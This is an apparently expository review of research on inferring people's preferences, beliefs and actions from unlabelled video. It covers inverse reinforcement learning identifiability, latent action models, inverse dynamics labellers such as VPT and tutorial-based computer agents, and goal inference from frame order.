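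They tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant program then used each key press to infer where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, the players crashed significantly less and landed successfully more often. Nobody can check the inferred beliefs against the players' actual beliefs, so the assistant's success is indirect evidence that the inference was roughly right.

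The test of reward inference used simulated people with false beliefs. A standard IRL method failed to learn what they wanted when it treated their beliefs as true, but succeeded when given the inferred beliefs. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than inferring beliefs first and then rewards. Reddy and colleagues add that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn. Even with known rewards, it needs several different tasks. If a person only tries to reach one target, a model in which she believes every action leads there can fit all her behavior.

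Passive records contain some activities with known rewards. Sport is the best example, which is why the study of beliefs mentioned earlier used tennis serves. But an observer can infer only beliefs about tennis from those serves. To interpret a film character's decision to leave her husband, an observer would need to know her beliefs about divorce, and the film offers no separate task with a known reward from which to learn them.

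### Preferences and irrationality

False beliefs are only one reason people fail to get what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents all such reasons, including false beliefs, with a *planner*, which maps a person's reward function to a policy. The paper assumes that the observer knows the true T and the person's complete policy, so observing more behaviour would add nothing. The observer must then split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

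Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. The proof takes two lines. It follows that whatever a machine does on someone's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss it causes at least half as large as the worst it could have caused.

Scientists meet this kind of problem all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually respond by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this response fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any can be:

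- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to be her policy.
- She gets a reward for whatever she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for whatever she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these accounts needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to describe people's biases as well as what they want, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. The realistic account has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which every reward changes sign and the planner pursues the opposite of what the person wants. In the mirror image, the woman in the park hates bread but is very bad at avoiding it.

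One technical objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and they state their results for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define precisely. This doesn't help the observer, who would have to know the true explanation to design such a language.

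A better reply is that nobody infers preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. The softmax rule already excludes the mirror image, because under it people are more likely to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions, which they call normative, solve the problem. They insist only that the assumptions cannot be learned from behaviour alone. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. Their result would apply to letters and confessions too, since writing a letter is also an action. An observer would have to assume that people often mean what they write, which seems a modest assumption. The proof does not show that the necessary assumptions are hard to state or that people would disagree about them.

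### Small errors in the assumptions

Since some assumptions are unavoidable, it matters how much error a slightly wrong one can cause. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* counts a model of human behaviour as robust to a given mistake only if, for every possible true reward function, the inferred reward function is within a chosen distance of it. Skalse and Abate find the exact conditions for this kind of robustness. They also analyse small disturbances in the observed policy and wrong values for quantities such as the discount rate. They conclude that, in the worst case, mild mistakes can cause very large errors.

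The bakery example shows how a mistake about T can produce such a case. Suppose the true chances of reaching the bakery are 51% by the left path and 49% by the right. The gap is 0.02, so R is 50. An observer who believes the chances are 49% and 51% is wrong by only two percentage points about each path, but will infer that R is −50. If the true chances were 90% and 40%, the same errors would change the inferred R from 2 to about 2.2.

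A wrong discount rate can cause similar errors over long periods. Suppose someone is deciding whether to start a project that yields a reward after 100 days, and the log-odds of starting are 1. If each day's delay reduces the reward's value by 1%, the reward must be worth 2.7 units. If the reduction is 2%, it must be worth 7.5. A video seldom contains enough information to tell which rate applies.

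We can't tell from the worst-case results how often real decisions resemble the first pair of paths and how often they resemble the second. A reward of 50 for a bread roll is implausible, and an observer with a sensible prior would suspect the estimate of T. But people do face near-ties, where their choices depend on small differences that a record is likely to get wrong. Finding out how common each case is would require data on real decisions, with independent evidence of what people knew and wanted.

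The more encouraging results of Hong and colleagues, described earlier, do not settle the question either. They measured error as the numerical difference between two reward functions, and Skalse and Abate object to this measure. Rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 for reaching the bakery are numerically close, but they make opposite behaviour optimal. Rewards of 2 and 200 are far apart, but they produce the same ranking of plans for getting there. However, the objection does not show that Hong and colleagues inferred wrongly ordered rewards in their experiments with real people.

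Better assumptions do improve the results, as they did for Alice the procrastinator and for the simulated people with false beliefs. Skalse and Abate mention an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that reduces the harm from a wrong T.

### When an unidentified reward is good enough

A machine may not need the exact reward function to make a good decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the observed agents would also produce the best behaviour in a new environment if and only if watching another agent there would reveal nothing further about the reward.

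They illustrate this with a grid in which wind pushes the agent. Because the wind is exogenous, the learner cannot identify the reward however many agents it observes. But after observing four agents under different patterns of wind, it could find the best policy for any other pattern. In an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, random shocks to productivity also made the reward unidentifiable, but the inferred reward still predicted how the firm would behave when the shocks became far more volatile. When the researchers also specified that the reward depended on only three quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the learner could identify it exactly. They gave the learner T in all these tests.

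Partial knowledge of T can also be enough for some decisions. An observer who hasn't counted the gates may still know that the bakery is easier to reach by the left path. The gap is then positive, so R must be positive too, and offering the woman a roll is a good idea. But the observer can't tell whether she would want to make a detour that lowers her reward by 3 units to get one. She would if the gap is 0.2 and R is 5, but not if the gap is 0.5 and R is 2.

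## Proofs about video in which actions are not labelled

The observer in the park had a list of the woman's choices and lacked only the transition function T. Video usually includes neither the choices nor T, only a series of observations, where o is one frame and o′ is the next.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) illustrates what is lost without action labels using a video of a television whose channel sometimes changes. Someone off camera may be using a remote control, or the set may be broken. Suppose the channel changes in 30% of minutes. The viewer could be pressing the button in 30% of minutes on a remote that always works, in 60% on a remote that works half the time, or never, if the set is broken. These viewers differ in how restless they are, but they all produce the same video, and a longer video would not help to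 tell them apart. Schur proves that, in general, footage of a single pattern of behaviour fits several combinations of hidden actions, choices and effects.

Footage of several people can help if the observer knows who is who:

P(o′|o, person e) = [the sum over actions a of P(o′|o,a) × πₑ(a|o)]

Actions have the same effects, P(o′|o,a), for everyone, but the policy πₑ differs from person to person. If the channel changes far more often for one viewer than for another, someone must be pressing buttons. Schur proves that footage of sufficiently varied people determines both the effects and each person's policy. Only the names of the actions are left undetermined, and a few labelled examples can supply them.

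"Sufficiently varied" is a demanding condition. If the only actions are pressing and not pressing, one viewer must always press and another must never press. Suppose the channel changes in 90% of minutes when someone presses and in 10% when nobody does. If the least active viewer presses in a quarter of minutes and the most active in three quarters, their channels change in 30% and 70% of minutes. Schur's method attributes to the actions only what is needed to explain the differences between viewers, so it would wrongly estimate that the channel changes in 70% of minutes when someone presses and in 30% when nobody does.

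The proof also assumes that the observer knows how many actions there are, that each frame shows everything relevant, and that people affect the next frame only through their actions. The last assumption fails if, for example, one viewer has a worse television than the others. When all these assumptions hold, the observer obtains T and the policies, which Cao and colleagues assumed the observer already had.

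### How a latent action model works

Most methods for unlabelled video do not use the identities of the people in it. A *latent action model* compresses the difference between two frames into a short code, z, meant to stand for the missing action. It has two parts:

z = inverse model(o, o′)

predicted o′ = forward model(o, z)

Training adjusts both parts together to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual second frames. The first frame already shows the room and the furniture, so z needs to encode only what changed, which researchers hope is what the person did. They can then train a policy to predict z from o, and use a small amount of footage with recorded actions to translate z into real actions.

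The code z has to be small. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) points out that otherwise the inverse model could copy the second frame into z, and the forward model could copy it back out.

Lachapelle proves that, under certain conditions, a slightly modified version of this training recovers the actions, giving each its own code with the same meaning in every scene. The set of distinct actions must be limited, each action must have a different effect, and the present frame and the action must fully determine the next frame. The situations in which people take a given action must also form one connected region, or the same code could mean "left" in one scene and "right" in another. Finally, the regions for different actions must overlap, or two actions could share a code.

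### What the code records when other things move

Lachapelle's conditions exclude anything that moves unpredictably by itself. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, allow for such movement but replace the neural networks with linear maps, which makes the problem simple enough to solve exactly. They treat each frame as a list of numbers and write:

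o′ = o + q + e

Here q is the change that the person's action causes, and e is the exogenous change, such as the movement of a passer-by. If q and e are uncorrelated with the first frame, training the model is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which q + e varies most. A code of one number keeps the direction with the most variance, a code of two keeps the top two, and the prediction error equals the variance in the directions left out.

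Suppose a hand moves along one axis with variance 1, and a passer-by moves along another with variance 4. If the code has only one number, the error is 4 when it records the hand and 1 when it records the passer-by. Training produces a code that records only the passer-by, because the training objective depends on how much things move, regardless of who moved them. A code of two numbers would record both. A few labelled actions could then show which part to use, but a policy trained to predict the whole code would also learn to predict passers-by.

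If nothing exogenous moves, q accounts for all the change. Zhang and colleagues prove that a code with as many numbers as the action then captures the action completely, without any action labels. Camera sensor noise does little harm, because it adds about the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most. In their simulations, the action and the movements of other agents each consisted of eight numbers. The code captured the controlled movements first when the other agents' movements were half as large. When the other agents' movements were twice as large, it captured those first, so a code of any length included them.

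Purposeful behaviour makes the problem worse. People usually move for reasons that are visible in the scene, such as a cup they are reaching for. The forward model can predict part of the movement from the first frame alone, so z needs to encode only the rest. If the cup's position explains 90% of the variance in the hand's movement, only 10% is left, and z can end up encoding the movement of even a distant passer-by instead of the hand's.

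| Scene | Hand movement that the first frame does not predict (variance) | Passer-by (variance) | A one-number code records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else in view | 1 | 0 | The hand |
| Distant passer-by | 1 | 0.25 | The hand |
| Nearby passer-by | 1 | 4 | The passer-by |
| Distant passer-by, hand reaching for a cup | 0.1 | 0.25 | The passer-by |

Lachapelle describes the extreme case, in which a person always does the same thing in the same situation and the forward model can make its predictions without z. Zhang and colleagues suggest using footage of more random, exploratory behaviour. This is reasonable advice for someone collecting data for a robot, but it is of little use with an archive of films.

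This makes preferences harder to infer, because IRL treats consistent choices as evidence of strong preferences, and those are the choices most likely to be missing from the code. For example, a driver who stops at every red light has a strong preference for stopping. A forward model trained on film of her will predict from the red light alone that the car slows down, so the code will register her braking only when she brakes in an unusual way.

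### What the remedies require

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the linear model, more footage or longer training would not remove the passer-by from the code. The passer-by's new position appears only in the second frame, so the forward model can obtain it only through z. As long as the exogenous changes are varied enough, every code that achieves the lowest possible training error contains some information about them. The same leak appeared in a working model for robots. The researchers gave its forward model a frame showing one robot and a code computed using a next frame in which a different robot had made the same movement. The robot in the predicted frame resembled the second one.

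Lee and colleagues also analyse three remedies. One is to process the frames with an image encoder that responds little to the background. This reduces the exogenous noise, which they show is the product of how often the background changes and how strongly each change alters the encoder's output.

Another remedy uses two recordings of the same action against different backgrounds. The model computes z from one recording and uses it to predict the next frame in the other. Under simplifying assumptions, this amounts to canonical correlation analysis, which finds changes that two datasets share. In the example, the hand makes the same movement in both recordings while the passers-by move independently, so z records the hand's movement even though the passers-by's movement has four times the variance.

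The third remedy trains the code to predict something that the background hardly affects, such as a recorded action. Lee and colleagues compare the predictions from two codes for the same movement against different backgrounds, and prove that:

average squared difference between the predictions ≤ 6 × average squared prediction error + 3η

Here η is the largest squared change in the target that the background can cause. It is zero for true action labels, so accurate predictions of them must be nearly the same whatever the background. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labelling 1% of the actions was enough to keep strong exogenous movement from degrading the code.

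Passive records rarely contain what these last two remedies require, such as two recordings of the same family dinner with different people walking past the window. A second camera would help with effects specific to one viewpoint, but it would film the same passer-by. Lee and colleagues also suggest using optical flow as a target. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each part of the image, and software can estimate it without labels. But a passer-by produces optical flow just as a hand does, so this target should help more with changes in colour than with people moving in the background.

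### When video is exponentially harder to learn from

A machine could also try to learn only the state from video, then learn what its own actions do by practising. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They train a *decoder* on video to assign each frame one of a limited number of labels, then freeze it. The machine then receives only these labels and learns by trial and error which action to take for each one.

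Two ways of training the decoder provably work when there is no exogenous noise. *Forward modelling* predicts a later frame from the label of the present one. *Temporal contrastive learning* uses the label to judge whether a second frame came later in the same video or from a different one. Misra and colleagues assume that the videos cover every state the machine might reach, that the people in them don't react to visual noise, and that different states lead to distinguishable futures. Under these assumptions, both methods recover the true states, apart from their names, from a manageable number of videos. They still work when noise is independent from one frame to the next, but exogenous noise that persists over time, such as people walking in the background, can make them fail.

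The illustration is a screen showing a grid of identical mazes, only one of which the machine will control. Without recorded actions, the decoder cannot identify which maze matters, so it must keep track of them all. The formal proof uses a simpler game that can be pictured as a row of 20 lamps, each starting on or off at random. One lamp belongs to the player, who switches it a third of the time in the training videos. The other lamps each switch by themselves equally often, so the videos look the same whichever lamp is the player's. Later, the machine takes the player's place and earns a reward if that lamp ends up on.

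With recorded actions, the player's lamp is easy to find because it switches exactly when the player acts. After 15 recorded actions, the chance that any of the other 19 lamps has matched them all is less than 0.3%. A decoder then needs only two labels, "on" and "off". Without recorded actions, it must distinguish every pattern of 20 lamps, which takes 2²⁰ labels, or just over a million, and every additional lamp doubles the number. The machine would then have to learn separately what to do for each label, so the data it needs would also grow exponentially with the number of lamps.

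The theorem gives a lower bound on the reward lost by using a smaller decoder, and the bound is small. With 20 lamps and at most 524,288 labels, there is at least one version of the game in which the machine falls more than 0.0125 short of the maximum reward of 1, however much video and practice it has.

Misra and colleagues tested the theory in a grid world, where an agent had to reach a key, and in two tasks from ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game. For exogenous noise, they overlaid each image with ten coloured diamonds that moved along fixed paths. Forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning both led to successful play without the diamonds. When the diamonds were added, temporal contrastive learning failed completely, probably because their paths were enough to show whether two frames belonged together. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in the grid world,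 and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. Diamonds that moved randomly in every frame of the grid world had little effect on forward modelling. ACRO, a method that learns by predicting the recorded action from two frames, did best on all the tasks. Its training does not favour encoding the diamonds, because they do not help to predict the action.

The theorem applies only to compact, frozen representations used for control. A machine that could revise its decoder during practice would find the right lamp by pressing the switch a few times. A list of 20 on-off values distinguishes all million patterns, and a machine that could examine the values one at a time would not have to treat each pattern separately. Misra and colleagues say that the bound also applies in general to latent action models, but they expect such models to do well in 3D games, where the player's action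 usually explains most of what changes on the screen.

The theorem also does not cover inferring preferences. The only part of its proof that applies to them is that the videos are identical, because an observer who cannot tell which lamp someone controls cannot learn her preferences from her choices. But human observers usually have other clues, such as a person standing next to a lamp.

### Confusing one's own actions with evidence

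A machine that fails to separate actions from other events can also draw wrong conclusions once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this for sequence models, which, like language models, predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

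The same mistake can affect the inference of preferences. Suppose a man wants tea on half of all mornings and coffee on the others. His butler hears the order and brings the right drink 95% of the time. The man grimaces on 10% of the occasions when he gets what he wanted and on 80% of those when he doesn't. A machine trained on silent film of the butler takes over the job, pours tea at random and sees a grimace. If it treats its own pouring as it would treat the butler's, it calculates:

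P(wanted tea | tea, grimace) ∝ P(wanted tea) × P(tea | wanted tea) × P(grimace | wanted tea, tea)

This gives a 70% probability that the man wanted tea. The middle term is valid for the butler, who had heard the order, but not for the machine, whose choice did not depend on what the man wanted. Without that term, the probability is 11%. Ortega and colleagues describe the correction as treating the action as an *intervention*, which means the machine can learn only from the action's effects.

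IRL also depends on the middle term, P(a|s,R), because it links a person's choice to what they want. A machine that learns from people and then acts among them must therefore keep the term for their actions but drop it for its own. The problem disappears if the machine also hears the order or can work it out from the film. Ortega and colleagues compare dropping the term to the way the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each movement command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. In unlabelled film, however, pouring the tea is just another change between two frames, so a model trained to predict the next frame has no separate action term to drop.

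## Experiments that recover missing actions from video

Pouring tea looks different from putting the pot down, so a model trained on enough video with recorded actions might learn to label the actions in other video. An *inverse dynamics model*, or labeller for short, predicts which action a person took at a given moment from the frames before and after it. Researchers train it on a small amount of video with recorded actions, then use it to label a much larger amount without them. By contrast, the latent action models described earlier need recorded actions only at the end, to translate their codes into actions.

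### Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI showed that labelling works on a large scale. They trained a model to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. They paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement, and trained a labeller on 1,962 hours of this play. On contractor footage it had not seen, the labeller predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

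The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They filtered out footage with overlays, such as the player's face, and footage from other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The labeller filled in the actions, and a second model learned to imitate them by predicting each action from the frames before it.

Labelling is easier than imitation because the labeller can also use later frames. When a player walks towards a tree, an imitator has to predict what he intends to do, while a labeller also receives the frames in which the tree loses a block. Baker and colleagues found that the labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitator. In a smaller test, increasing the labeller's training data beyond 100 hours of contractor play led to little or no further improvement in the imitator.

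The imitator learned to chop trees, hunt animals and swim. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After more imitation of early-game videos and a long period of reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Human players given the same goal made one in 12%. Reinforcement learning without the videos made almost no progress, since collecting even one log takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button.

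The researchers wrote the rewards for that reinforcement learning themselves, one for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The model had learned how people dig from 70,000 hours of play, but nobody had tried to use that play to infer what the players wanted.

### Screen recordings and tutorials

Researchers have since used the same two steps for driving, computer use and artificially generated robot video, according to *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026). Computer use suits the method because most clicks and keystrokes change something on the screen. Labelling by hand can be slow and expensive. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of 22,000 tasks that took six months and more than $32,000 to annotate.

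Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One model detected when the presenter acted, and another worked out the details, such as where the presenter clicked or what they typed. The first model found 70% of the actions in test recordings. Human reviewers checked 500 of the second model's answers on ordinary tutorials and accepted 66% of them. They accepted an answer if the action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen, so they could have accepted a wrong action that would have had the same effect.

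These imperfect labels were still useful. Lu and colleagues trained a small agent on the tutorials and then on clean human demonstrations, and it completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test on a working desktop computer. When trained only on the clean demonstrations, it completed 9.3%.

Song and colleagues collected their labelled data by running a program that clicked through live web pages, which produced about 600,000 steps with known actions. Their labeller predicts one of six actions: click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. It got 91.7% of actions right, including positions and text, but this was measured on more automated browsing, not on the 53,125 human tutorials it later labelled. Training on those tutorials raised one general-purpose model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 1.9% to 13.0%. It raised the score of UI-TARS, a model already specialised in computer use,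 from 27.3% to 31.1%.

They also labelled the same tutorials with an older method that got 72.3% of actions right in their test. Those labels raised the general-purpose model's score to 5.4% but lowered UI-TARS's to 23.8%. Poor labels can evidently help a model that is weak at using computers but harm a stronger one.

*The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the largest project, in which the San Francisco company Standard Intelligence trained a labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and applied it to 11 million hours of video. If a "K" appears on the screen, someone probably pressed the K key. Copying text changes nothing visible, so the labeller can detect it only when the user pastes. An agent trained on the labeller's output did better at mouse tasks than one trained on the contractors' own data, but it learned typing more slowly, which the company attributes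 to errors in the labels. These are the company's own results, and it gives no accuracy figure for the labeller.

| Labeller | Training data with recorded actions | Video labelled | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 1,962 hours of Minecraft | About 70,000 hours | 90.6% of key presses |
| Lu and colleagues | 154 hours of screen recordings, for finding actions | 39,000 tutorials | 70% of actions found; 66% of details accepted |
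| Song and colleagues | About 600,000 steps of automated browsing | 53,125 tutorials | 91.7%, on automated browsing |
| Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours of screen recordings | 11 million hours | None given |

The copying example also shows a limit that more data won't remove. If someone copies a passage and never pastes it, the video gives the labeller no evidence of the copy. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, from the research group p(doom), describes an openly available labeller and claims to recover only the actions that are "visually implied by the frames".

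### Rare actions

A labeller can have high overall accuracy and still miss nearly everything of interest. Suppose a player in a driving game holds the accelerator 80% of the time, steers left 20% of the time and right 20%, brakes 2% of the time and almost never presses the restart key. A program that always predicts the accelerator alone is right about 88% of the time, averaged over the five keys, but never detects a turn.

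For this reason, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) measured each key separately in *Pixels to Keys*. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a labeller finds most of the presses and raises few false alarms. Their best labeller for the driving game Trackmania learned from just 25 minutes of play and had an overall accuracy of 94%. Its F1 score was 0.92 for accelerating but 0.69 for braking. The same method reached 91% accuracy on Cyberpunk 2077, a first-person game, with F1 scores for individual keys ranging from 0.47 to 0.79. Some presses are hard to see in the video, such as steering while the car is pinned against a wall.

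Lu and colleagues' detector found 80% of scrolls and 76% of clicks, but only 8% of separate key presses. Those key presses include Escape to cancel and shortcuts to undo, which are some of the better signs that a user regrets what he just did. Likewise, a driver's braking reveals more about what she cares about than the minutes she spends accelerating. Inferring preferences therefore requires accurate labels for the kinds of actions that tend to be labeled poorly.

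Labellers also do worse in unfamiliar settings. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* describes one trained on 267 hours of logged play in 29 PC games. Pillai and colleagues report that its keyboard accuracy fell to 63% on one unseen game and 28% on another. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes the general point that labelling errors build up at the edges of the training data, where a model most needs reliable labels.

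### Latent actions in games and robots

In 2023, Schmidt and Jiang introduced LAPO, the latent action model that much of the later work builds on. They trained it on 8 million frames from a collection of simple video games. In 2024, Bruce and colleagues presented Genie, which applied the idea to 30,000 hours of video to build game-like worlds that a user can control. Pillai and colleagues point out that each model learns its own set of actions rather than recovering the true key presses.

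Robotics researchers liked the idea because there is far more video of human hands than of robot arms. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* that LAPA, a model initially trained only on videos of people handling objects, later outperformed OpenVLA, which was initially trained on expert robot demonstrations with recorded actions. They add that such successes came from footage in which little moved except the hand or the robot.

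By 2026 robotics researchers were combining the two routes with generated video. DreamGen, as *VeriTouch* (2026) describes it, generates videos of a robot doing a task, then fills in the actions with either an inverse dynamics model or a latent action model. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) starts with video of a person, replaces the person with a robot, and uses a labeller to estimate the robot's joint movements. The labeller's estimates of wrist position were less accurate than those from software that reconstructs the human hand, so the researchers corrected the wrist estimates and kept the finger labels. The finished labels describe how a robot could make the same movement, which is what a robot needs, but they are a less direct record of what the person did.

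### A controlled test with distractors

The proofs in the previous section imply that a latent action model will fail when the background moves more than the person. Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a running walker, a hopper and a walking humanoid. They collected 5,000 recordings of expert movement for each, then added background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's colour as distractors. They set the difficulty so that a policy trained on every true action could still match the expert, which meant any failure would be due to the latent actions and not the task.

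The researchers evaluated the latent codes in two ways. First, they used a *linear probe*, which estimates the true action as a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. Its error shows how easily the action can be read off. Second, they trained a policy to predict the codes and a small decoder to turn the codes into real actions, using between 2 and 128 labelled recordings for the decoder. They then scored the resulting movement, with 1 meaning it did as well as a policy trained on all the true actions.

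LAPO struggled once the distractors were present. Simply imitating the few labelled recordings, and ignoring the rest of the video, worked better. Nikulin and colleagues then made four changes to the model:

- They compared frames up to ten steps apart instead of adjacent ones.
- They enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192.
- They had the model predict a compact summary of the next frame instead of every pixel.
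- They shifted, rotated and distorted the images at random to keep training stable.

Together, the changes improved the latent actions eightfold, as measured by the linear probe. Enlarging the code helped, as the theory suggests, because it left room to encode both the cheetah and the background.

Performance improved much less, at most doubling, and the model ended up only slightly ahead of plain imitation of the labelled recordings. A probe can pick out the action and ignore the rest of the code, but a policy has to predict all 8,192 numbers, most of which describe the background.

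Using the labels earlier made the larger difference. The usual procedure uses them only to train the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used them while the model was learning its codes, by requiring the codes to predict the recorded actions. With labels for 2.5% of the data, this raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to a score of 0.44. It also allowed a smaller code. Cutting the code to 64 numbers reduced the supervised model's performance by 16% and the unsupervised model's by 63%. The supervised model performed better on new background videos than an ordinary labeller, because the labeller had trained only on the small labelled set.

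These results probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tuned the latent models using the true actions, which aren't available for real film. In the main test, the labels also came from the same body as the video. When the video showed three of the bodies and the labels came from the fourth, the supervised model did no better than imitating the labels alone. A robot that learns from films of people also has to learn from a different body, and the backgrounds are busy too. LAPA shows that a model can transfer what it learns from human hands to a robot when the background has little movement, so the problem may be combining a new body with a moving background.

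### Masking out the background

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, replace the labels with an outline of the body. Someone draws a box around the body in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, an existing program that separates objects in images, traces its outline from then on. Their model, MaskLAM, differs from LAPO mainly in counting only the prediction errors inside the outline during training. Recording a passer-by's movements in the code therefore doesn't reduce the training error.

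They tested it on the same four bodies with fewer background videos, and on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table gives performance with distractors as a share of the expert's.

| Method | Extra help while learning the codes | Four bodies | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 8% | 64% |
| The label-supervised model of Nikulin and colleagues | 128,000 recorded actions | 57% | 78% |
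| MaskLAM | Outlines from SAM 2.1 | 36% | 83% |
| MaskLAM | Exact outlines from the simulator | 38% | 84% |

The paper reports a probe error up to 3.51 times lower than LAPO's and performance up to 4.97 times higher, using the simulator's exact outlines. These headline figures fall to about 3.4 and 4.7 with outlines from SAM 2.1, so the gains depend little on perfect outlines. On the four bodies, MaskLAM still trails the model that had labels, even though its codes with exact outlines had a slightly lower probe error. Fechner and colleagues suspect that labels produce codes that are more robust over long runs, when a policy drifts into situations its training data did not cover. All the methods still needed some recorded actions for the decoder, though on the robot arm MaskLAM came close to its best performance with 2,000.

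An outline shows which body to watch but not what made it move. Fechner and colleagues mention a commuter on an escalator, whose motion depends partly on the machinery. The same problem arises with the pilot in the cockpit. When turbulence jolts his head, the movement is inside the outline, so the code records it along with his nods.

### What a correct list of actions leaves undecided

All these experiments measure either how well the recovered actions match the real keystrokes or joint movements, or success at a task. The possible actions are few or known in advance: five keys, six kinds of mouse and keyboard event, or the movements of a simulated body's joints. Researchers can often rerun software to obtain the transition function, so a good labeller could turn a recording of someone using it into nearly the kind of data that IRL was designed for. Film of a dinner party has no such list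 of possible actions, and nobody can say in advance whether letting a remark pass should count as one.

Even a perfect list of actions would leave open why the user took them. Suppose a screen recording shows a dialog box for replacing an old report with a new one of the same name. Half a second later the user clicks "Replace", and the labeller records the click at the exact pixel. One user might click because she wants the old report gone. Another might want to keep the old report but wrongly believe that he has a copy elsewhere. A third might dismiss every such box by reflex, without reading it.

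If all three were nearly certain to click, the click does not change the odds between them. An observer who treats it as an informed choice makes the same mistakes as with the closed café and the pilot's reflex blow. A more accurate labeller would not help, but later frames might, for instance if they show the user searching for the copy without finding it.

Lu and colleagues' labels show what happened on the screen but not why, so they have a language model, GPT-5, write a reason for each step. They give it the action, the screen before and after, and a transcript of what the presenter said within a minute either side. Song and colleagues use another language model to write reasons, and adding these to the examples given to OpenAI's o3 raised its score from 23.0% to 24.3%. This shows that the reasons help an agent, but a reason can help without being the presenter's own. For example, "Replace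 the old file with the new version" would suit all three users.

The transcript is better evidence, since a presenter who says "I have a backup, so I'll overwrite this" has stated her belief. But tutorials are an unusual sample of human behaviour. The presenter is saving a made-up report to show viewers how, and she may not care what happens to either version.

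## Experiments that infer goals and rewards without recorded actions

Even a complete record of a user's clicks doesn't show why the user clicked, so some researchers try to infer the goal directly, without the actions. A person who sees an empty glass, a hand holding a jug and then a full glass can tell that the hand was filling the glass, without a record of how the wrist turned. A program that draws the same conclusion still needs a substitute for the missing actions and transition function T. Researchers have used the order of the frames, how probable the frames look, a model of how people plan, and the state in which people leave their surroundings.

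### Scoring later frames higher

People often stop when they have what they wanted. Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, built a method on this by pretending that the last frame of a video earns a reward of 1 and every other frame earns nothing. The value of a frame then depends only on how much of the video is left:

V(frame) = γ^(number of frames remaining)

With γ = 0.9, the last frame of a ten-frame video is worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first 0.39. A neural network learns to predict these values from the image alone, so it can also score frames from new videos. The method needs neither T nor the actions because it assumes an expert takes the shortest route, so the number of frames remaining measures the distance to the goal.

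After training on 10 videos of people pouring liquid, the network assigned a low value to an empty glass in a new video and higher values as the glass filled. The main test used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. Edwards and Isbell trained the network on 1,000 recordings of an expert program, then rewarded a new agent at each step with γV(s′) − V(s), the discounted value of the new state minus that of the old one. On levels it had not seen, the agent learned significantly faster than with standard reinforcement learning.

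Over a whole game, the values of the states in between cancel out:

total discounted reward = γᵀ × V(last state) − V(first state)

Here the exponent T is the number of steps. The agent's total depends only on where it ends up and how quickly, so the method relies on the assumption that the last frame shows the goal. Edwards and Isbell apply the rule even to recordings that don't end at the goal. The rule suits CoinRun because the game ends when the player reaches the coin. But a home video of a birthday party may end with someone stacking chairs, and the rule would then treat stacked chairs as the party's goal. The assumption also fails for a walk taken for pleasure, because the final frame is no better than the others.

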